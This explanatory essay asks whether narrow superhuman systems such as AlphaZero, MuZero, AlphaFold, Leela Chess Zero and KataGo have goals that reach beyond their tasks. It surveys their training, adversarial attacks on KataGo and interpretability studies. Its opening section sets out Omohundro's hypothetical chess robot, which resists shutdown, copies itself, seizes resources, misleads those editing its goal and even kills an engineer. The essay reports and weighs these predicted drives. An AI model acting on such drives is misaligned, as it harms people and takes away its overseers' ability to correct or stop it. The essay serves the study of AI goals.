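# What Superhuman Specialist Systems Such as AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaFold Show About the Reach of Their Goals

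## The chess robot of 2008 and the specialist systems that followed

A specialist system is an AI system trained from scratch on one kind of task, with inputs and outputs that all belong to that task. The London laboratory DeepMind built the best-known examples: AlphaZero, which plays board games; MuZero, which learned to play games without being given their rules; and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They far surpass people at their tasks, and none has shown any sign of pursuing anything else. Researchers disagree about what this proves. The dispute goes back to 2008, when the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted that, without special precautions, a robot whose only goal was chess would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources from others.

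### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007) made the case in a lecture and, a few months later, in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published in a conference volume in February 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a second lecture, given in March 2008, begins by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. The argument applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

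The chess robot's goal is to maximise the number of games it will win in the future. Economists use the term "utility function" for a rule that assigns such a number to every possible outcome. For each available action, a system that maximises expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

Rewriting its own software is among the most valuable actions open to the robot, because a better search algorithm improves its performance in every later game. But an accidental change to its goal would last just as long, and would be a disaster by the robot's current goal. Omohundro concludes that such a system would study its own workings closely before altering them, and would write its goal down explicitly as a utility function. He relies here on a theorem from economics that an agent whose choices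 fit no utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles.

Simple arithmetic then shows why the robot would resist shutdown. Suppose it would win 10,000 more games if it kept running and none if it were turned off. An action that lowers the chance of shutdown by one percentage point adds 100 expected wins, so the robot should take it unless the action also loses more than 100 expected wins. The robot has the same kind of reason to acquire more computing power, energy and money. Nobody has to program it to want to survive, because survival is an instrumental goal, which a system pursues only as a means to another goal. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because he expects them in any sufficiently advanced system whose designers have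 not explicitly counteracted them.

The 2008 lecture qualifies its chess robot example. The robot would probably keep a count of its wins in an internal register. If its utility function referred to the register, the robot could simply raise the count and stop playing chess. The rest of the argument therefore needs a utility function about events in the world, namely games that the robot actually plays and wins.

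Omohundro restated the case in 2012 and 2013 with grimmer examples. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a chess robot that expects an engineer to keep trying to unplug it acquires the subgoal of killing the engineer, because its utility function has no penalty for murder. It breaks into computers for processing power and robs banks to pay for chess books and tutors. It also resists anyone who tries to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

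In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced his earlier argument to single sentences, each of which combines a goal with a fact to reach a recommendation. For example, if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play chess when it is off, then it should try to stay on. A robot can act on such a sentence only if the fact is true, the robot represents that fact, and it has an available action that makes use of it. These requirements are considerable when spelled out for the five drives he lists.

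| Predicted behaviour | What the robot must represent | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Resist shutdown | A power switch exists, and no games follow its use | Interfere with the switch or the person at it |
| Acquire resources | Computing power and money exist elsewhere and would improve its play | Buy them, take them or break into them |
| Resist a change of goal | It has a goal, and people can edit it | Guard the goal or mislead the editors |
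| Copy itself | It is a program that other machines could run | Send its files to those machines |
| Improve its algorithms | How its own code works | Rewrite the code |

In his 2007 lecture, Omohundro assumed a self-improving system that has a model of its own programming language, program, hardware and the logic it reasons with, and that can change all of its parts. He did not think early systems would have these abilities, but he claimed that any goal-driven system would move towards them once it became advanced enough. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh separate the claim that such drives could arise from the stronger claim that they very likely would.

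### The chess programs that did none of this

Superhuman chess programs already existed when Omohundro gave his lectures. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) recounts that chess programs kept improving beyond the human level for the next two decades. None is known to have resisted shutdown, copied itself or sought more hardware. Stockfish, the open-source program that dominates computer chess championships, even shuts itself down when it receives an invalid command, after printing the reason for the error, according to the announcement of version 19 (Stockfish, 2026). This is very different from how the robot of 2008 would behave, but Stockfish's programmers wrote the behaviour in, so it is not evidence of a disposition.

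Another reason the older programs are weak evidence about goals is that very little in them came from training. People designed the search in Deep Blue and the Stockfish of 2016, and chose the features these programs used to judge positions, such as king safety and pawn placement. To find out what dispositions training produces, we should examine the later systems, which owe their skill to training.

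### Training, in outline

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It consists of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. Together, the layers turn an input, such as a chess position, into an output, such as an estimate of who will win. The parameters start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, each of which slightly improves a quantity called the training objective, which the developers choose.

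In supervised learning, the developers have examples labeled with the right answers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) gives the example of a network that has to identify which photographs from an animal shelter show cats. The training objective measures the gap between the network's answer and the correct one, and each training step shrinks that gap.

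In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, often only after many actions, and training makes the kinds of action that led to good scores more likely. For a game, it is enough to know who won, and nobody has to identify the right move on each turn. In a two-player game, the system can also learn by playing against itself, which is called self-play, so its opponent is always exactly as strong as it is. Arthur Samuel of IBM used a version of self-play for a checkers program in the 1950s.

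A training objective is part of the procedure that produces a network, and developers can write it as a line of mathematics before the network exists. A network's disposition is what the finished network tends to do across situations, including ones it has never met. People have to discover it by testing the network or examining its internal activity. In everyday talk, people blur the two when they say that AlphaZero "wants" to win because its makers scored it on winning.

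### AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaFold

AlphaZero appeared in December 2017. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. A tree search, which looks ahead through sequences of moves, uses both outputs to choose what to play. Its only reward was the result of the game, with plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. Starting from the rules and random play, it reached a superhuman level within 24 hours in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It played 100 chess games against the 2016 champion version of Stockfish without losing any.

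MuZero followed in 2019. It takes in a board position or, for Atari video games, images from the screen, and it outputs a move or a joystick action. Its rewards were game results and points. AlphaZero had used the rules of each game to look ahead, but DeepMind did not supply these rules to MuZero, so it had to learn a model of each game to do the same.

Randolph explains in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind began work on AlphaFold in 2018 to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it with supervised learning on structures that laboratories had already determined, so its objective was accurate prediction rather than winning a game. In 2020, the second version dominated CASP, a blind test against unreleased experimental structures. The third version, from 2024, added predictions of how proteins interact with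 DNA, RNA and possible drugs.

Both fields have since moved past these systems. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, rates up to 44 points higher than its predecessor on the Elo scale of playing strength. ESMFold2, which Biohub (2026) released in May, predicts how antibodies attach to their targets more accurately than AlphaFold 3.

### One algorithm, several networks

AlphaZero is an algorithm that combines self-play, search and adjustment, though descriptions tend to make it sound like a single player with three games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, calls it surprising that AlphaZero can play three different games with one architecture, and credits it with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the algorithm, which Silver and colleagues ran with almost the same settings on all three games. They changed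 only the amount of random noise that made the program explore, scaling it to the usual number of legal moves.

DeepMind trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each of chess, shogi and Go, starting each from random parameters. The same algorithm can therefore learn different games, but none of the three resulting networks can play the others' games. The chess network takes in a board encoded according to the rules of chess, and its outputs represent chess moves. It has no output for putting a captured piece back on the board, which shogi allows. A question about AlphaZero's goals, or how far they extend, is therefore about one of these networks together with its search, and that network has experience of only one game.

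### Three questions, one inference and one objection

Talk about a chess program's goals runs together three questions that can have different answers.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, says that the goals belong to the people who defined the search, not to the program. Others use "goal" more loosely, for any outcome that a system steers towards from many different starting points. In that sense, AlphaZero plainly has the goal of winning.

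If a system has a goal, the goal's reach is the range of situations and parts of the world over which it would steer the system's behaviour. "Pick the move that gives the best chance of winning from this position" has a short reach and no bearing on power supplies. "Bring it about that I win as many games as possible", which is roughly the utility function Omohundro gave his robot, reaches to anything that affects how many games it wins. During a game, the two goals can lead to exactly the same moves.

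Whether an outsider could tell which goal a system had depends on what the system can do, what information it receives and how much researchers can read from its internal activity. A goal might extend well beyond the board and leave no trace in a record of only chess games.

Many people find this record reassuring. They infer that a narrow training objective produces a narrow disposition, and that more skill at the task does not widen it. Training adjusted AlphaZero's chess network only to predict good moves and results in chess, and never rewarded an effect on anything else. The resulting program plays far better than any human. If great skill brought a broad appetite for resources or survival, some sign of it should have appeared by now in AlphaZero, MuZero, AlphaFold or the many strong programs around them, and none has. People who accept this inference often also expect that a future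 machine trained for one job will care only about that job, however good it becomes.

The objection is that these systems' actions, inputs and perhaps internal representations were confined to their tasks, so they had no way to show wider goals. Every action open to AlphaZero in chess is a chess move, so it could not act on a wider goal, such as obtaining another processor, even if it had one. Its input is a board position, with no information about switches, engineers or other computers. If training never gave the network a representation of such things, it could not form a goal about them. In either case, the objectors say, the record would look the same even if a narrow training objective did nothing to keep a system's goals narrow.

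## AlphaZero and its relatives: how they play when only the result is rewarded

AlphaZero and the programs modelled on it have real choices within a game, so their play is good evidence of what they steer towards there. They play for the win with great skill, but they do little to secure the other things human players usually want along with it, such as a wide margin, a quick finish or a chance to catch out a weaker opponent. Both facts follow from how these programs choose moves and from training that rewards only the game's result.

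### The training loop

In symbols, AlphaZero's network is a function of the position *s*:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is the policy, the list of move probabilities, and v is the value, the predicted result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. θ stands for the network's parameters. DeepMind took most of the method from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero in detail.

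Before each move, the program grows a search tree from the current position. For every move *a* in a position *s*, it keeps three numbers. N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the move, Q(s,a) is the average predicted result of the positions found beyond it, and P(s,a) is the probability the policy gave it. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, each in three steps:

1. From the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
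2. It adds that position and runs the network on it once. If the game is already over there, it uses the actual result instead.
3. It passes this value back along the path, adding one to each N and updating each Q.

The term U makes the search explore:

U(s,a) = c_puct × P(s,a) × √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The sum counts all visits to moves from *s*, and c_puct is a constant. Suppose that c_puct is 1 and there have been 100 visits. Move A has a policy probability of 0.5, 79 visits and an average value of 0.30, so it scores 0.30 + 0.5 × 10/80, or about 0.36. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and an average of 0.20, so it scores 0.20 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.40. The next simulation tries B, although A has the higher average. Each visit to B shrinks its U, so if B keeps turning out worse, the search goes back to A.

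After the search, AlphaZero plays the most visited move if it is in a match. In training, it picks a move at random in proportion to the visits, so that its games vary. The search uses the same formula and network to choose the opponent's replies, so it treats every opponent as another copy of AlphaZero.

In self-play, the program makes both sides' moves in this way until the game ends. Each position then comes with the search's visit proportions, written π, and the final result, written z. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss:

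l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the value prediction. If v was 0.6 and the player won, the term is 0.16, but if the player lost, it is 2.56. The second term shrinks as the policy comes closer to the search's choices. If the search made all its visits to one move, the term is 1.20 when the policy gave that move a probability of 0.3, and 0.22 when it gave 0.8. The third term penalises large parameters, which helps stop the network from fitting chance patterns in its training games. The search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so each round of games gives the policy stronger moves to imitate. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games.

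Much of the skill comes from the search. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it played the move its policy rated most probable. An account of such a player's disposition should therefore consider the network and the search together.

### Where the reward enters

The result z is the only term in the loss that measures how well a game went. Captured pieces, territory and the length of the game earn no reward. The search's choices also shape the policy, but those choices are based on predictions of z or on actual results. Length affects the result only through the rules. For example, fifty moves without progress make a chess game a draw, so AlphaZero's input includes a count of such moves.

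After training, AlphaZero's parameters stay fixed, and it receives no reward from a match. The network's value output is a forecast computed from the board, and the actual result is not fed back to the network afterwards. It is therefore misleading to say that AlphaZero plays a match in order to get reward. Reward shaped the network during training, and the search now picks moves with good forecasts.

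Some of AlphaZero's behaviour does not come from training. Silver and colleagues had it resign matches when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%. Because DeepMind set this rule, the resignations are not evidence about whether AlphaZero is disposed to take every chance of winning, just as Stockfish shutting down after an invalid command is not evidence of a disposition.

Within the game, AlphaZero does pursue instrumental goals. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes its plans as serving one final goal, the result, through goals that depend on the position, such as capturing a particular piece or controlling more of the board. AlphaZero readily drops these goals when another course improves its forecast of the result more. In one line that the paper analyses, it calculates giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, then continuing with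 quiet developing moves. A player that valued material for its own sake would be unlikely to do this.

### Points given away in Go

In Go, the player with more points wins, and White usually receives a bonus that includes half a point, which rules out draws. AlphaGo Zero receives the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty.

Suppose that one move wins by 20 points with probability 0.97 and another wins by half a point with probability 0.99. AlphaZero scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so the first move is worth 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 and the second 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The program should play the second, giving up 19.5 points of margin for a two-percentage-point better chance of winning. A player who wanted a high score would choose the first, because its wins contribute about 19.4 points on average, compared with about half a point for the second.

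If both moves are certain to win, each has a value of +1, so Q is the same for both and only U directs the search. U is larger for the move with the larger P/(1 + N), so the visits end up roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. The program then plays the move the policy already rated most probable, or one that a tiny error in the value output makes look better. Training on such games does not push the program to keep the extra points.

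AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played endgame moves that lost points. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) trace this to its win-or-lose reward, because a win rate close to 0 or 1 cannot be used to tell good moves from poor ones. They built a program, SAI, from Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, and trained it to superhuman strength on a small 9×9 board. SAI played fewer of these point-losing moves than Leela Zero.

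SAI's network predicts how the chance of winning would change if the player received x bonus points:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the expected lead in points and β measures how certain that lead is. Take β = 0.5, and compare a move that keeps a lead of 20 points with one that lets it fall to 15. Without a penalty, the chances of winning are nearly equal, at 0.99995 and 0.9994. If the search applies a penalty of 20 points, so that the first move leaves an even game, the chances become 0.50 and 0.08, and the move that wastes points is rated much worse.

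A setting controls how far SAI's search shifts the score in this way. At one extreme SAI plays only to win, and at the other it treats every position as balanced and tries to gain as many points as possible. Yet the network learned only from wins and losses, in games with many different bonuses. The same network can therefore be used to pursue a larger margin or to ignore the margin, depending on what the search adds up.

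### Long wins in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that volunteers built using AlphaZero's published method. It was notorious for shuffling its pieces in won endgames instead of delivering checkmate. The cause is much the same as in Go. Mate in three and a sixty-move manoeuvre are both worth +1 if both are certain to win. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's loss function has no penalty for taking longer, and they found positions in which it chose slow strategic wins. Human players tend to simplify when they are ahead, partly because they have limited time and energy. Shuffling lowers the program's expected result only when the fifty-move limit comes close enough to threaten the win.

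In the forum thread *Lc0 ... the GOOD and the BAD*, Su proposed a very small bonus for shorter wins, which would break ties without affecting other decisions. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) describes a similar addition, a "moves left" output that predicts how much longer the game will last. The search could use it to choose the shorter of two winning routes. The developers also hoped to use it when generating training games, so that the policy itself would learn to shuffle less. Predicting the result more accurately would not have had the same effect, because both routes lead to the same result.

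### A forced draw

Schut and colleagues also show AlphaZero, playing Black, in a drawn endgame with queens on the board. It pushes a pawn to g4, which forces the draw at once. A grandmaster in their study objected that Black could have made a quiet queen move without risk and waited for White to make a mistake. "Practically no one would play it because g4 is basically offering a draw", the grandmaster said.

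Suppose a human playing White would lose one game in five after the quiet move and draw the rest. The quiet move is then worth 0.2 to Black, and the pawn push is worth 0. But AlphaZero's search uses its own network to choose White's replies, and the network finds the drawing moves. The search therefore values both moves at 0 and, as in a won endgame, its forecast gives no reason to prefer either.

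A draw is worth less to AlphaZero than a win, but its search has no way to represent an opponent who makes human mistakes. The example is therefore evidence about its model of the opponent at least as much as about its goal.

### Teaching Leela to beat weaker players

Leela Chess Zero's developers later changed that model because they wanted the program to play at odds, which means starting the game without one or more of its pieces. A program missing a queen will lose to an opponent as strong as itself, so it needs moves that people are likely to answer badly.

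They started with a feature chess programmers call contempt. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that the user enters the difference in Elo rating between the players, and the search adjusts its predictions of wins, draws and losses to match. The policy stays the same. Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, compares this to telling Leela that its opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for the openings with the best winning chances.

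Contempt had limits, because the ordinary networks had trained on few piece-odds positions. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play was especially poor without bishops. The network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence", and neglected the pawn weaknesses caused by their absence.

The developers therefore began to train special networks. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a December 2025 discussion, that these were much stronger than contempt alone. According to Kolby Mcgowan, another developer in that discussion, the training games are played between a Leela network that starts a piece down and a network that imitates human play, and the two never swap colours. The trained network thus learns odds play for one side and human play for the other, and the search can look for moves that people tend to miss. Each network takes between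 100,000 and 500,000 games, according to Kaufman. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that one early version, playing a knight down, scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

More search made Leela better at queen odds only up to about 800 positions per move. Beyond that, it found the strong replies that a human would miss, so it stopped setting traps. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changed how the search handles the opponent's turns. After a set number of visits, the search freezes the distribution of the opponent's replies and then draws from it at random. The simulated opponent can therefore still make mistakes while the search continues to improve Leela's own moves. Against a fixed opponent at queen odds, ordinary search won 35% of games at 800 positions per move and 25% at 20,000, while Joshi's version won 58% and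 82%.

The resulting programs play very differently from AlphaZero in the forced draw. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an essay on the chess site Lichess, shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid a trade, although this worsens its position against a strong opponent. In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 fast games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won, by 20 points to 14. Participants found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela usually allowed a repetition of moves when it was still far behind. This makes sense when only the result counts, because a draw is better than a probable loss.

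The developers made Leela far better at setting problems for human players by changing its opponents in training and its model of the opponent in search. They did not have to give winning more weight. A program's style can therefore change greatly while its goal stays the same, so it is risky to infer the goal from the style.

### Attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, although its search also gives some weight to the score. The attacks test whether "trying to win" still describes such a program in positions unlike those it trained on.

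Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. The adversary learned only from its own moves in these games, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo, it started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

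The first successful adversary took one corner and left stones inside the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer scoring rules on which KataGo had trained, the stray stones stopped KataGo's area from counting, so the adversary won. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and trained a new adversary. This one lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

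KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another attack that beat the retrained program in most games.

| Attack | Protection | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pass (Wang and colleagues) | None | None | 99.9% |
| Ring (Wang and colleagues) | Rule against early passing | None | 100% |
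| Ring (Wang and colleagues) | Rule against early passing | 4,096 visits | 95.7% |
| Ring (Wang and colleagues) | None | 10 million visits | 72% |
| Larger ring (*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*) | Training on earlier attacks | 65,536 visits | 56% |

Both adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained lose to human amateurs, so they did not beat KataGo by playing good Go. The weakness is not limited to KataGo, since human experts have learned to use the ring strategy against several superhuman programs. Wang and colleagues also discuss a separate attack by Timbers and colleagues on a replica of AlphaZero. That attack won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

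The assumption that KataGo is trying to win predicts its moves very well in ordinary games but badly in ring positions. One explanation is that KataGo still chooses the moves it forecasts will do best, but the forecasts are wrong. Another is that its behaviour in these positions no longer serves winning at all. The attackers win less often when KataGo looks further ahead, which favours the first explanation, because looking ahead should correct a mistaken forecast but not restore a lost aim. Still, KataGo loses most of these games even with 10 million visits per move.

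The attacks are thus better evidence that KataGo plays some positions badly than that it has a different goal. They also show that skill in familiar positions is a poor guide to behaviour in unfamiliar ones. Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because the program exploits them against itself, but it leaves weaknesses in positions that its own games rarely reach. Someone who had seen only KataGo's games against professionals would have had no reason to expect it to lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

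### Bad search, indifference or a goal

Some people think that odd endgame moves reveal nothing about a program's goals because they are only a side effect of the search, and there is some evidence for this. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2020), a forum discussion, one player suggested that Leela would do better with a "solver", a search that keeps track of proven wins. Haque (2021) compared Leela's moves with perfect endgame play. According to Husna's (2024) summary, more training and deeper search both produced more optimal moves, but in some positions the network's first choice was right and a small search replaced it with a wrong move. Those moves are errors and reveal little about Leela's goals.

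But faulty search cannot explain all of the wasted points. A move that gives away ten points and keeps a certain win is not an error for a program that counts only wins. Better search would confirm that the win is safe, but it still would not favor moves that save the points. SAI is the best test because its designers could change the quantity that the search compares while keeping the same network. When they did, the program played for points, as we would expect if the waste came from indifference to the margin.

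A player that cared even slightly about margin or speed would show it when all its moves win, because it could then pursue a larger or faster win without risking the result. So when Go programs waste points and chess programs shuffle their pieces in won positions, we have good reason to think that training on results alone did not also produce a strong preference for large or quick wins. This behavior is much weaker evidence about preferences that no move on the board could satisfy.

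A less innocent possible explanation for long games is that the program liked playing chess and delayed checkmate to keep playing, a little like the robot that Omohundro imagined. But such a program should delay systematically, for instance by making a pawn move each time the fifty-move limit came near and then shuffling its pieces again. It should also give up some safety to make a game last. A program indifferent to the length of the game would give checkmate whenever its policy happened to favour the mating move, and a tiny bonus for speed would be enough to make it finish sooner. Indifference is the simpler explanation, since the loss function gave no credit for extra moves.

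## What chess networks represent, and what they leave out

A chess program's moves cannot reveal an interest in anything off the board, but such an interest might still leave traces inside its network. Researchers who examine chess networks have mostly looked for chess knowledge and planning, and have found a good deal of both. Their results help to show whether such a network pursues the single goal of winning, and whether it represents anything outside the game that it could have a goal about.

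### Probing and patching

When a network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The version of Leela Chess Zero that researchers have studied most closely has 15 layers, and each layer produces 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Individually, these numbers rarely have an obvious meaning.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. To find out whether a network represents the safety of White's king, for instance, they collect its activations on thousands of positions, label each position as safe or unsafe, and train the probe to predict the labels. The most common kind, a linear probe, only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it can do little computation of its own. As a check, researchers train the same probe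 on a network with random parameters or on the raw input. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training has put the information into a form that is easy to read.

The network may still not use that information, and activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the network on a "clean" position and on a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They then rerun the clean position, but at one place in the network, such as one square in layer 10, they substitute the activations from the corrupted run. If the output changes a lot, it depended on information at that place. Ablation is a blunter test, in which researchers set some of the network's numbers to zero and see what goes wrong.

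### Human concepts without human games

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed AlphaZero's chess network for a wide range of human concepts in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). These ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), to broader ones, such as mobility or the overall evaluation of a position. Chess engines already compute many of these concepts, so the team could label positions automatically and repeat the probing at every depth of the network and at many stages of its training.

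The probes recovered many of the concepts more accurately from the activations than from the encoded board. AlphaZero learned only by playing itself, so it cannot have copied these concepts from people. They developed in a very similar way in a second training run, which suggests that they come mainly from the game rather than from chance.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from the human concepts. Early in training, material (the total worth of each side's pieces) explained most of it, and king safety and mobility became important only much later. This fits what AlphaZero's play suggests about its instrumental goals. The network starts with a rough proxy for winning and learns subtler ones as its predictions improve. But the researchers warn that their probes measure correlation and cannot show that the network uses a concept. The probes also recovered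 the concepts only partially, so AlphaZero's version of king safety may differ from a grandmaster's.

### Look-ahead inside the network

AlphaZero and Leela look ahead with a tree search that people wrote. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether Leela's network also looks ahead when it picks a move without that search. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves and a much smaller network does not, because a network could solve easier puzzles with simple rules of thumb instead of looking ahead.

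In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network chooses the knight move because it leads to this checkmate, its choice should depend on activations at h4, even though the knight never goes there.

Across the puzzles, patching the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered them by only 0.55.

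The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's, using 4,096 numbers that control how much information passes between each pair of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of these numbers to zero lowered the correct move's odds enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe could also read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a random network. These figures come from difficult puzzles that Leela solves, and the network may rely far more on rules of thumb in ordinary positions.

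*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and the seventh seems to be close to the network's limit. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Corrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other, as one would expect if it had represented both lines.

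So the network does some of the lookahead that its designers meant the search to do. Without the search, such a program would be weaker, but it would still do more than react to the current position.

### Winning moves that later layers discard

Leela's policy output normally uses the activations of the last layer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, also applied it to every earlier layer to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. They used the same network as Jenner and colleagues and similar criteria for choosing puzzles, but looked for puzzles the network gets wrong. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output did not.

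Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate. The look-ahead still worked, since patching gave much the same pattern as in solved puzzles, and probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

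To find out what displaced the solutions, the researchers measured how strongly each layer favours safe moves. An older version of Stockfish supplied scores for features such as king safety. For each layer, they took the change in the score that each legal move would cause, Δc(m), and weighted it by the probability π(m) that the layer gives the move:

Δc = Σ_m π(m) × Δc(m)

Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 50 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a layer gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average change in king safety is −30 + 4 = −26. If a layer gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is −5 + 9 = +4. By this measure, Leela's early and middle layers lean towards attack, and its late layers lean increasingly towards safety.

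The team then changed the activations in layer 13, just before the final layer, to make the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures. But besides restoring discarded solutions, the change let the network solve about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Apparently it makes the network play more boldly in general, which helps with puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices.

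Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar case in a newer Leela network. White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network assigns this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers switched off the network's internal signal for White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%. They conclude that the network had given too much weight to defence.

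### Is winning the network's only goal?

A habit of caution that usually helps Leela's network win, but causes mistakes in some unusual positions, would explain these failures without a second goal, safety, that competes with winning. It would also explain why the late layers make the network much stronger. In a tournament that Sandmann and colleagues ran between the layers, the moves available just before the final layer rated 1,670 Elo, and the moves after it rated 2,268.

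The training objective did not reward these failures either. Leela's policy is trained to match the choices of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move, so training on these positions would have pushed the policy towards the solution. The positions probably never came up in training, and the network applied a tendency it had learned from others.

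Even so, the network alone looks more like a collection of learned tendencies, most of which serve winning most of the time, than a system that has the goal of winning and acts on it. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, its value output correctly rates the position after the winning move above the position after the move that its policy ranks first. The complete program is closer to having a single goal, because it finds the solutions when given enough search.

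A narrow training objective therefore does not guarantee a disposition that matches it exactly, even in a game with a single reward. This should worry anyone who infers a system's goals directly from its objective. But the mismatch in Leela is between winning and playing safe, and both concern only the board, so it is not evidence that training produced a goal that extends beyond the game.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

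Leela's network learned from the choices of a search program, so it is not very surprising that it acquired some look-ahead. Agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban had no search program to learn from. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to play a box-pushing game without built-in search or a built-in model of the game. For each square, their probes could read the direction from which the agent would later step onto it and the direction in which it would push a box off it. Together, these readings formed routes across the level. The agent extended the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that turned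 out to be blocked. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before acting.

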